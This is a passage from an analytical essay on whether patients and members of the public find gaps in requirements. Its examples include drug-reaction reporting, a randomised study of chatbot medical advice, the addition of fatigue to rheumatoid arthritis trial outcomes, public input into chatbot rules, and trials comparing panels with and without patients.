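| Ratio | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The professionals' reports give a clear signal of liver damage, but the combined reports fall below the threshold because patients reported many other reactions, such as tiredness, which made liver damage a smaller share of the total. Combining reports can also help. If professionals and patients each report tingling in the hands twice, only the combined reports contain enough cases to count. Regulators can avoid most of the loss of signals by analysing each group's reports separately as well as together.

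The combined reports pointed to 47 serious reactions missing from the drugs' official product information. Product information is a written requirement that doctors rely on, so if a drug proved to cause any of these reactions, the omission would be a gap in the specification. But the reactions were leads for investigation, and the reports do not show how many of the 47 the drugs caused.

Other comparisons vary so widely that a regulator can't use a single percentage to predict how much patients will add. A review cited in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that professionals' voluntary reports omitted between 11% and 35% of the reactions that patients reported, and that medical records omitted between 5.6% and 66%.

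### Chatbots that do well alone and badly with people

Developers often test the medical knowledge of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with questions from doctors' licensing exams. A model can pass such a test and still be of little use to a worried person at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues investigated this gap in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

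Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to imagine themselves in these situations. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

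| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, fewer than 34.5% of participants in each model group named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

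Information was lost in both directions. Many participants left out symptoms, probably because they didn't know which ones mattered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study in which doctors had already reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

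Participants also left out correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random. Inconsistent advice from the models was part of the problem. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

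The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Tests with other language models playing the patients were not much better at predicting this. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

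A lack of medical training does not fully explain the results. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 doctors also failed to diagnose significantly better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. In addition, the participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill and worked from written scenarios. A person in real pain knows more about it than a scenario can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

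### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said current versions of ChatGPT answer health questions significantly better. That is very likely true, but the models in the study could already answer most of the questions correctly. A better model would help more if it prompted users for missing symptoms and made its main advice hard to overlook.

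Several studies in 2026 tested newer systems without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health service, launched that January, on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* partly repeated this test with five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They scored 70.1% on messages written as a patient might write them and 63.6% on exam-style questions. An expert's choice of test format can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

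Google has since had real users try systems that guide the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 American adults, compared a chatbot that had few instructions with two versions of an assistant that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and people who used the assistants were more likely to feel prepared. This is encouraging because the assistants were designed to deal with what people leave out. But the study measured how prepared people felt, and someone can feel well prepared and still choose the wrong course of action.

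Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, although in up to six conversations they put something right or filled a gap. Because the researchers did not compare these patients with any others, the study can't show whether they would have done as well without the chatbot.

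### Revealing a failure and stating one

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study did not have to notice that anything was wrong. One trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". The failure appeared only when researchers compared participants' answers with the doctors'. The participants revealed the failure by using the system, whereas a reviewer tells the people in charge that a requirement is wrong.

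Most of the lay people in these studies supplied reports that others had to assess or combine to identify a failure. The blind users said when they were stuck and how badly, and the researchers worked out which problems the guidelines omitted. Hospital patients described what had happened to them, and doctors decided whether it was an adverse event. A patient who sends in a Yellow Card reports a suspicion about one drug, but a signal emerges only from many reports.

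People can reveal a failure without understanding it, speaking confidently or being believed, so testing with users is especially useful when people don't know they are being harmed. Someone who wrongly decides to stay at home with a dangerous headache has no reason to complain at the time. But the test needs participants who resemble the people affected, a realistic task and a reliable way to recognise a wrong result. Even experts can struggle to recognise one. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two trained raters assessed 12 conversations from Bean's study, and where a model had failed to respond, one saw a technical fault and the other saw hostility.

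Statements can cover things that no tester thought to include. Patients in Weissman's study reported injuries that began after they went home, which an observer on the ward would never have seen. A user test is limited to the tasks its designers choose, so a test of booking concert tickets cannot reveal that the theatre has no way to reserve a wheelchair space by phone.

These comparisons therefore support watching affected people use a system, or asking about their experiences, more strongly than they support asking them to review a draft specification. A direct test would be to have blind people read draft accessibility guidelines and list what is missing, then use websites that follow the draft exactly. Any problem they met on the websites but had not listed would be one that their review of the draft had missed.

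## Surveys and consensus exercises on what a requirement should say

Some organisations ask affected people directly what a requirement should contain. One of the best-recorded examples is from rheumatoid arthritis research. In 2002, patients said that fatigue was an important part of the disease that drug trials did not measure. Four years later, the conference that sets standards for such trials recommended measuring it.

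### Seven measures without fatigue

Rheumatoid arthritis is an inflammatory disease that causes painful, swollen joints and disability. Doctors used to disagree widely about whether a treatment for it was working. Kirwan, Heiberg and colleagues (2003) report that when 38 rheumatologists judged the progress of the same five patients, some reached opposite conclusions. European and North American trials also measured different things, which made their results hard to combine. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for trials, this led researchers to hold the first OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) conference in 1992.

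The doctors and methodologists agreed on a core set of seven outcomes for every trial to measure: pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, X-rays, the patient's overall opinion and the clinician's overall opinion. Regulators and drug companies adopted it. The set included patients' own reports of their pain and their overall opinion, but Kirwan and Hewlett (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, found no mention of fatigue in the discussions that produced it. A trial could therefore measure all seven outcomes and still not show that a drug left people exhausted.

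Some experts already knew about the problem. Kirwan and Hewlett cite studies of fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis from 1990 and 1993, one in a nursing journal. At OMERACT's 1996 conference, delegates listed fatigue among patients' major concerns and noted eight ways to measure it, but no action followed for six years. The omission therefore counts as overruled rather than missed, although nobody seems to have argued against measuring fatigue.

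### From a complaint to a vote

In 2000 the delegates were trying to decide how much a patient's score has to change before the change matters. They realised they needed patients' views on this and invited some to the next conference. Eleven patients from seven countries came in 2002 and joined a workshop with 46 researchers and organisers. The patients named three important effects of the disease that the core set left out: fatigue, disturbed sleep and a reduced sense of well-being. One patient later recalled that when a delegate remarked that everybody gets tired, another patient jumped up to say that this was nothing like ordinary tiredness.

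The organisers had found these patients through personal contacts and wanted people who could contribute in unfamiliar surroundings. Such a group can't show how common a problem is, but it can point out that something is missing. If a problem affects a fifth of patients, the chance that a random group of 11 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^11 ≈ 91%.

For a problem that affects one patient in 20, the chance is 43%. But people recruited through personal contacts are not a random group, and a problem found only among patients whom researchers never meet would probably not have come up.

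Researchers next checked the suggestion with other patients. In an earlier Irish study, 58 women had rated the importance of their symptoms, and pain had come first, but the questionnaire had not asked about fatigue. Four years later, the researchers followed up with the women and added fatigue to the list, and it replaced pain as the symptom they most wanted to improve. Their illness may have changed by then, but the first questionnaire could not have shown whether fatigue mattered to them.

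Patients in five British and four Swedish discussion groups also described fatigue as important. Researchers then sent a questionnaire based on the British discussions to 323 patients. Fatigue and well-being ranked just below pain and independence, and above the joint symptoms that make up two of the seven items in the core set. At the 2004 conference, 95% of delegates agreed that fatigue was an important symptom, and 86% agreed that it might deserve a place in the core set after further work.

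Much of that work concerned how to measure fatigue. OMERACT requires a scale to measure what it is supposed to measure, to distinguish between states that differ, and to be practical. A review found 23 fatigue scales in use, six of which had adequate evidence of meeting these standards. In the vote that followed in 2006, 89% of delegates agreed that trials should measure fatigue whenever possible, 9% were neutral and 2% disagreed (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007, *Patient Perspective*). Patients made up only a quarter of the workshop that drafted the proposal, and probably a smaller share of the full conference, so the result mainly reflects how many professionals now accepted the idea.

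Delegates voted to recommend measuring fatigue in addition to the core set, but *Progress on Incorporating the Patient Perspective in Outcome Assessment in Rheumatology* (Kirwan, Newman and colleagues, 2009) describes fatigue as part of the set. Work on sleep, which patients had raised at the same meeting in 2002, had by then produced only a shortlist of four promising questionnaires.

### Does fatigue add information?

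If fatigue simply follows pain or inflammation, measuring it adds little to a trial that already measures those. To test this, the 2006 workshop analysed how patients' scores had changed in three datasets. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much of the variation the other measures could not explain. They then added up these amounts and calculated each measure's share of the total.

| Measure | Dublin (53 patients) | Bristol (24 patients) | Two North American trials (1,043 patients) |
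|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Tender joints | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Swollen joints | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Pain | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Blood test for inflammation | 8% | not included | 26% |
| Physical function | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Patient's overall opinion | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Clinician's overall opinion | not included | 6% | 11% |

Kirwan and colleagues concluded that fatigue's unique contribution was similar in size to that of the established measures. That describes the shares fairly, but a measure's share doesn't show how much information it adds. Suppose there are eight almost interchangeable measures, and the other seven explain all but 2% of the variation in each. Each measure's share is then 12.5%, and it would still be 12.5% if 50% of the variation in each were unexplained. In the North American data, by far the largest of the three sets, fatigue's share was 13%, about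 what an equal division would give.

Random error also counts as unexplained variation. A fatigue score chosen by rolling dice would appear to contribute a lot, because nothing else in the trial could predict it. In a small test, 12 patients rated their fatigue twice before treatment, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.65. This suggests that about a third of the variation between patients was error or short-term change.

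Pollard, Choy and colleagues took the opposite position in the title of a 2006 paper, *Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis reflects pain, not disease activity*. Choy was also an author of the workshop's report. The two positions can be reconciled, because pain and fatigue can usually rise and fall together and still respond differently to a particular drug. In one study of 15 patients, fatigue improved by 1.0 standard deviations and pain by 0.68. In another, with 49 patients on a different treatment, fatigue improved by 0.92 and pain by 1.37. These studies are small, but measuring only pain would have given a poor idea of the change in fatigue.

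The answer also depends on the purpose of the core set. *Patient Perspective on Outcomes in Rheumatology* (Kirwan, Newman and colleagues, 2009) suggests that patients and clinicians may be describing the same disease in different words, that patients may be describing their health more broadly, or that patients may mainly want to know how the disease affects their lives. A list designed to track inflammation can reasonably omit fatigue caused by poor sleep, but one designed to show whether treatment improves patients' lives can't. OMERACT had set out to find measures relevant to both patients and clinicians, so omitting fatigue was a failure by its own standard. The evidence that many patients find fatigue severe and want relief from it is a stronger argument for measuring it than the analysis of shares.

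### Novices and veterans

Around the 2010 conference, researchers interviewed 16 patients and 16 professionals about what patients had contributed. The interviewees agreed that fatigue would not have been on the agenda without patients. One rheumatologist admitted they had never heard of fatigue as a problem in the disease before patients raised it at OMERACT. When the rheumatologist returned to work and asked patients about it, nearly all said they had it.

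The interviewees were recalling events from eight years earlier, and most had come to support patient involvement. OMERACT helped pay for the research, and the interviewer had attended its conferences as a patient since 2002. However, the researchers did look for critics, and found two more when two of the critics turned out to have changed their minds. The patients were more modest than the professionals. Almost none could name a substantial contribution of their own, though they believed they had made one.

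In *What Has Been the Effect on Trial Outcome Assessments of a Decade*, de Wit, Abma and colleagues count 58 patients who took part in six conferences from 2002. The first patients had little or no research experience, but later ones received a glossary, training and an experienced partner, and some gave talks and co-wrote papers. This gave them what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which they needed to follow an argument about measurement. But some delegates worried that experienced patients would start to think like professionals and lose the outsider's view that made them useful.

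The history of fatigue gives this worry some support, because novices raised fatigue at their first conference and the interviewees found patients' later contributions harder to identify. But the most obvious omissions would probably have come up first whoever attended. A conference could avoid relying on one kind of patient by asking newcomers what is missing and experienced patients how to measure it.

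### Ratings from both sides

Many groups now set core outcomes with a Delphi survey, in which people anonymously rate a list of items, see a summary of others' ratings, and rate the items again. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research* lists taking part in a Delphi survey and being a full member of a research team among the roles open to patients. Since patients and professionals rate the same items, their answers are easy to compare.

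Evangelidis, Tong and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 1,200 people to rate the importance of outcomes in trials of haemodialysis, the treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. About a fifth were patients or their carers. Patients and carers rated the ability to travel 0.9 points higher than professionals did on a nine-point scale, while professionals rated death and hospital admission 1.0 point higher. Both groups rated fatigue highly. In a similar survey on kidney transplants the same year, Sautenet, Tong and colleagues found that both groups rated loss of the transplanted kidney among the most important outcomes. Patients and carers gave more weight than professionals to skin cancer, depression and the ability to work.

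The direction of the differences varied. Professionals rated depression higher than patients did in the dialysis survey, but lower in the transplant survey. An expert who assumes that patients always care more about mood and less about survival will therefore sometimes be wrong. The differences were modest, and the two groups agreed on most of the top-rated outcomes.

Even a large difference can disappear when organisers pool the ratings. Suppose 80 professionals and 20 patients take part, and an outcome needs 70% of them to call it critical. If 18 of the patients and 32 of the professionals do so, the pooled result is

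(18 + 32) ÷ 100 = 50%,

and the outcome is left out although 90% of the patients wanted it. Reporting the groups separately avoids this. The feedback between rounds creates another difficulty. A patient who lowers a rating after seeing the doctors' scores may have learned something or may simply have given way. First-round ratings are therefore better evidence of what each group thought independently.

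Like the first Irish questionnaire, a Delphi survey depends on the items it lists. If organisers take the items only from earlier trials, they are likely to repeat those trials' omissions. They can reduce this risk by interviewing patients first and letting participants add items.

### The research that patients want

Patients and researchers can also disagree about which treatments to test. In 2000 Tallon, Chard and Dieppe compared published research on knee osteoarthritis with the research patients wanted. More than 80% of the randomised trials had tested drugs, but only 9% of the patients wanted more research on drugs. Many were more interested in knee replacement, or in education and advice.

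Crowe, Fenton and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2015, using priorities from 14 partnerships run by the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research questions. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments mentioned in these priorities, 37% of those in registered trials without commercial funding and 86% of those in commercial trials.

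Clinicians helped to choose those priorities, so the gap is between patients and the clinicians who treat them on one side and those who fund and run trials on the other, rather than between lay people and experts. Much of it exists because companies need trials to get a drug approved and seldom have anything to gain from testing an exercise class. Funders may know what patients want and still have no incentive to pay for it. A preference for more research on exercise doesn't show that anyone made a factual error, but it is evidence of a failure if a funder's stated aim is to answer patients' questions.

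The method used to reach agreement can affect the result. *Be an ambassador for change that you would like to see* describes a Dutch approach, the Dialogue model, which collects each group's priorities step by step and then brings the groups together to reach a consensus. This should help protect knowledge that only one group has, which the hidden-profile experiments suggest is easily lost in a mixed discussion. To find out whether patients change the outcome, researchers need to compare groups that include them with professionals working alone, as they did in a Canadian trial of setting priorities for local health care.

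### Public views on a chatbot's rules

AI companies have begun to consult the public about the written rules for their models. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

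Each participant saw between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of replies, a random ranking would match people's choices 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the disagreement may have come from the ranking model, which had to interpret a document that leaves much unspecified. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model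 might have ranked the replies differently.

OpenAI then had to work out which rule, if any, needed changing. It tried this both with a reasoning model and with a researcher who read participants' answers. The researcher could tell from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. In the terms used earlier, participants detected the failures and OpenAI diagnosed them. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether its proposed changes were what they had meant.

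The company's decisions varied, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports.

| Subject | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad audience | OpenAI clarified that the rules allow it | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | OpenAI kept its restrictions, despite substantial support for relaxing them | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
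| Erotica for consenting adults | OpenAI postponed a change | It wanted more research and product development |

The first change corrected a real fault, since a rule that readers can interpret in conflicting ways is badly written whatever their politics. The other two are mostly disagreements about values. OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political targeting, because someone who judges a single campaign message has no reason to consider what happens when a chatbot writes a different one for each of a million voters. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of its method, since participants judged each reply without weighing principles against each other. A survey that explained the risk and then asked again would show how much support remained.

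The survey was also unlikely to find the kind of omission that patients found at OMERACT. OpenAI chose the requests, so participants could not easily raise a situation it had not thought of. It also recruited them for variety in age, education, background and use of AI, rather than because a chatbot had failed them.

### Rules in people's own words

OpenAI's follow-up partly addresses the first problem. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains criteria for a good reply that the same participants rated and, in some cases, wrote. For each request, participants scored six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

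Some of the criteria are specific enough to guide a model. For a request about using forged papers to adopt a child from Guatemala, a good reply should refuse and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. GPT-5's standard chat version refused without suggesting one, while the reasoning version directed the user to Guatemala's adoption authority. Other criteria conflict. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked, and another wanted relevant Islamic context.

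Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences considerably better than an individual's.

For finding faults, the way OpenAI combined the criteria matters more. In the full data, it multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each of these had only one rating. If its author gave it the maximum of 10, it counted for

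10 × 1^(1/4) = 10,

while a criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 6 counted for

6 × 16^(1/4) = 12.

A shorter version kept at most four criteria for each request, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Selecting criteria this way is sensible for summarising what a group wants, but it may drop a point that only one person knows about. OMERACT instead asked more patients about the patients' suggestion before deciding whether to keep it. OpenAI could likewise show each new criterion to other participants before deciding whether to keep it.

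The Model Spec has since changed a great deal. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five underlying values. The survey used requests based on the February 2025 version, so its results don't show whether people would agree with the new one.

### What other developers asked

Anthropic ran an earlier experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that about 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers then trained a model to follow the results. Participants could vote on one another's additions, so a rule one person proposed could win wider support.

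Meta has instead used public deliberation. Its 2025 forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, brought together representative samples of the public. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which helped run it, participants discussed policy proposals in small groups and prepared questions for a panel of competing experts. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. Deliberation gives participants more information than a quick ranking exercise does, and may bring out knowledge that they would otherwise not share. However, the discussions followed an agenda of proposals, and a forum's advisers can influence what participants learn by choosing the experts. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a later forum with 503 people in India and the United States, in which Microsoft and four other companies also took part.

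A much larger survey does not necessarily find more faults. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and how they wanted it governed. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, which is a good reason to consult people outside them. But Anthropic did not ask about the rules for its own models, so the survey could not reveal a mistake in them.

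One of its results also shows why asking people what worries them may not identify those most affected. Of the respondents, 56% worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI, and about a fifth of these said that losing access to it tomorrow would disrupt their lives significantly. Among the 44% who did not worry, about a third said so. That makes

0.56 × 1/5 ≈ 11%

of all respondents who were worried and would be significantly disrupted, and

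0.44 × 1/3 ≈ 15%

who would be disrupted but were not worried. Disruption is not the same as harm, since most people would also struggle without electricity. But a company looking for people who depend on its product would miss more than half of them if it spoke only to those who were worried about it.

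## Trials that compare panels with and without patients

Patients got fatigue onto the agenda at OMERACT, but nobody knows whether the professionals would have added it a few years later without them. Finding out would require a comparison with a similar group of professionals working without patients, and such comparisons are rare. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) ran the first trial of involving patients in decisions about care for a whole population, which they reported in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*. They noted that more than 200 earlier trials had tested ways of involving patients in decisions about their own treatment.

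### Six communities in Quebec

Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with about 145,000 people, has six local health centres. In 2010 the regional health authority required each centre to choose priorities for improving the care of chronic diseases such as diabetes. The centres had to choose from a list of 37 quality indicators, such as how easily patients can get an appointment. The authority then wrote these choices into the contracts that held each centre to account for its funding.

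In all six communities, patients spent a day discussing their care, and each then voted for five indicators. An independent expert randomly assigned three communities to involve patients further. There, the professionals saw the results of the patients' vote and spent two days choosing priorities with five or six of the patients. In the other three communities, the professionals did not see the vote and chose priorities among themselves. In total, 83 patients and 89 professionals took part, though about a fifth of those counted as patients had no chronic condition.

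Boivin and colleagues ranked the indicators twice, by how many patients chose each one and by how many professionals did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients took part | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Professionals decided alone | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Communities that involved patients also gave higher priority to access to primary care, helping people manage their own illness and links with community organisations. Professionals working alone preferred to reduce emergency visits and improve the technical treatment of single diseases. None of them chose timely appointments, which patients had ranked second. This could have led to a specification failure, in which a centre met every target in its contract while patients still struggled to see a doctor.

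Involving patients cost an average of $9,427 per community, making the process 17% more expensive, and groups with patients took 10% longer to agree. Professionals were equally willing to use the chosen indicators whether or not patients had been involved.

### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement rose because both groups changed their priorities. Professionals came to favour timely appointments, while patients moved towards support for self-care and away from respect and empathy, which few professionals had chosen. As in a Delphi survey, the patients may have learned something or simply deferred to the professionals, and the correlation rises by the same amount in either case. If the patients had simply adopted the professionals' ranking, the correlation would have reached 1, but the priorities would have been the same as if no patient had attended.

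In the other three communities, agreement was unlikely to rise because neither side learned what the other thought. The trial is therefore good evidence that patients can influence professionals, which sceptics had doubted, but it can't show that the resulting priorities were better. The patients do have some outside support on appointments, because Boivin and colleagues cite international studies that ranked Canada and the United States last among developed countries for access to primary care.

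The menu also limited what patients could discover. *Target for improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers made it. They collected 1,489 indicators from earlier work, kept the 801 that met their criteria and removed duplicates. Five experts then shortened the list, rating each indicator partly on whether existing information systems could measure it, so a problem that clinics did not record was unlikely to stay on it. Because the experts had approved nearly everything on the menu, patients could show that professionals had undervalued an item but not that they had missed it. The best opportunity to find an omission came before the trial, when nine patients and 11 professionals checked a draft. The researchers added two indicators in response to their comments.

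Six communities is also a small number. There are 20 ways to choose three communities out of six, so even if involving patients had no effect, there was a one in 20 chance that the three communities most disposed to agree would all be in the patient group. Boivin and colleagues accounted for the grouping of people into communities and still found a clear difference, with a 95% confidence interval for the extra rise in agreement from 0.12 to 0.58. However, their programme combined a day of preparation, a separate vote and a joint meeting, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the separate vote may have helped a good deal.

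### Two panels and a brain scan

*Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing whether patients notice omissions, because its two panels drafted questions from scratch. Both worked on the same medical guideline, about a type of brain scan that shows deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The questions determine which evidence the guideline's writers look for, so a guideline can answer all of them correctly and still omit what patients need to know.

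Each panel had eight members. After everyone had received the same training, the researchers assigned the doctors at random. One panel also included a man with mild cognitive impairment, his wife, the wife of a man with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The other panel instead had four doctors from the guideline committee who did not specialise in dementia. This was a sensible choice because it gave both panels some members who were new to the subject.

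The two panels worked on separate floors and produced largely similar questions. Both asked how accurately the scan diagnosed Alzheimer's disease and considered the same three groups of patients, and their lists of benefits and harms mostly overlapped. But each panel also proposed things the other did not.

| Only the panel with lay members | Only the panel of doctors |
|---|---|
| Whether impairment develops within 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 years | How common positive scans are among people without Alzheimer's dementia |
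| How fast a person will decline | What follows from having a scan, including costs and quality of life |
| Which type of dementia a person has | How accurate the scan is when combined with a standard examination |

The outcomes on timing and decline match what the lay members said in the meeting. The man with cognitive impairment wanted to know how the disease would progress so that he could plan his life. The doctors working alone had asked only whether the scan could predict a later diagnosis of dementia. Their list records what doctors produced without hearing from patients, and most of the case histories have no such record.

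Surprisingly, only the doctors' panel listed quality of life as an outcome. The mixed panel discussed the benefits and harms of having a scan but decided not to make them formal outcomes. Reporting only the left-hand column would overstate the lay members' importance.

One panel of each kind is too few to tell how much of the difference came from the lay members. Two all-doctor panels would also have produced different lists, as usability experts do when they watch the same recordings. The mixed panel also met 76 minutes longer, and its doctors had suggested time points too. Armstrong and colleagues knew which panel each transcript came from when they analysed it, and the investigator who first coded the discussions had an interest in patient engagement. Several panels of each kind, with judges who did not know which panel had written each list, would give a much better answer.

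In the recordings, four specialists and organisers spoke more than 80% of the words in each panel. The four lay members spoke 14%, so if they did add the questions about decline, they did it while saying little. The non-specialist doctors in the other panel also spoke 14%.

### Doctors' objections to the patients' questions

Before the two panels met to agree on a final set of questions, the researchers invited public comments on the drafts (Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues, 2019, *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*). Of the 54 people who responded, 35 were neurologists, and the researchers could identify only two as patients or members of the public. Several respondents wanted to exclude people without symptoms, because regulators had not approved the scan for them. Others doubted that the scan could predict decline, because amyloid plateaus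 early in the disease.

The researchers had also surveyed 107 patients, carers and advocates and 114 clinicians. The first group considered people without symptoms extremely important to include, while the clinicians ranked them low. Patients and carers worried more about a scan missing the disease, while clinicians worried more about a scan wrongly suggesting it. That is mostly a difference in values, because the two groups could agree on how often the scan was wrong and still disagree about which mistake was worse.

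The combined panel kept the questions about decline and about people without symptoms. One of the moderators pointed out that a guideline can ask whether doctors should use a scan without having to recommend it, and that a clear recommendation against it could be very helpful. This answers the objections well, because the lay members wanted the guideline developers to find out whether the scan could predict decline and had not claimed that it could. If amyloid does level off too early to be useful, patients would benefit from knowing that.

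The survey probably helped the panel resist the professional comments, because it showed that others shared the four lay members' views. Armstrong and colleagues also record points with no clear connection to the guideline, such as the effect of lifestyle on dementia. They note that these could be seen either as issues that professionals overlook or as an unnecessary use of time.

### Do patients help trials find volunteers?

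Most randomised studies of patient involvement have examined only whether it persuades more people to join a trial. Recruitment is a serious problem, and only 56% of the trials funded by one large British programme recruit as many people as originally planned.

Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, combined seven randomised studies and found an odds ratio of 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.34. If 100 out of 1,000 people would normally join, the odds are 100 to 900, and involvement would change them to

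(100 ÷ 900) × 1.16 ≈ 0.129,

which corresponds to about 114 people. That is 14 extra volunteers, and the interval allows for anything from one to 30.

In nearly all of the seven studies, patients or members of the public had helped to design or deliver information about a trial. More recent evidence suggests that the effect is smaller. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (Parker, Mongelli and colleagues, 2026) includes six studies, with 27,805 people, of leaflets that researchers had improved, for example by testing them on the kind of people who would receive them. About 7.2% of people who received an improved leaflet joined the trial, compared with 6.8% of those who received the usual one. Parker and colleagues concluded with high certainty that the improvements made little or no difference. By comparison, telephoning people who had not replied to a postal invitation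 raised recruitment by six percentage points.

Crocker and colleagues also added 12 non-randomised studies to look for the conditions under which involvement worked best. The odds ratio was 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had lived with the illness, as a patient or carer, and 1.07 when none had. The difference was statistically significant and is what Collins and Evans would predict.

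There are several reasons to treat this result as a lead rather than a finding. Nobody assigned trials at random to work with patients or with other members of the public, so the two groups of studies may have differed in many other ways. Crocker and colleagues judged 11 of the non-randomised studies to be at serious risk of bias and the twelfth at critical risk. When a paper did not mention lived experience and its authors did not reply to questions, they assumed that there was none. They also listed 11 characteristics to compare in this way. If none of the 11 made any difference, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result as striking as this one (P = 0.02) would be

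1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 20%.

Two of the non-randomised studies show how much the results varied. In Arizona, partners from Catholic churches, some of whom were at high risk of diabetes, planned a campaign to recruit Mexican Americans. The odds of joining were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of joining were less than half those of recruitment through the health system. The Michigan researchers suggested that people may not have wanted others in their congregation to know about their illness.

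Enrolment is a poor measure of whether patients find faults. A patient who notices that a leaflet plays down an unpleasant side effect has found a real fault, but correcting it may well reduce the number of volunteers. Crocker and colleagues also found no study of how involving patients in choosing a trial's question or designing the trial affects enrolment. The best evidence on recruitment therefore concerns leaflets, and does not test changes to the rules on who could take part, like those AIDS activists demanded.

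### Trials that found no benefit

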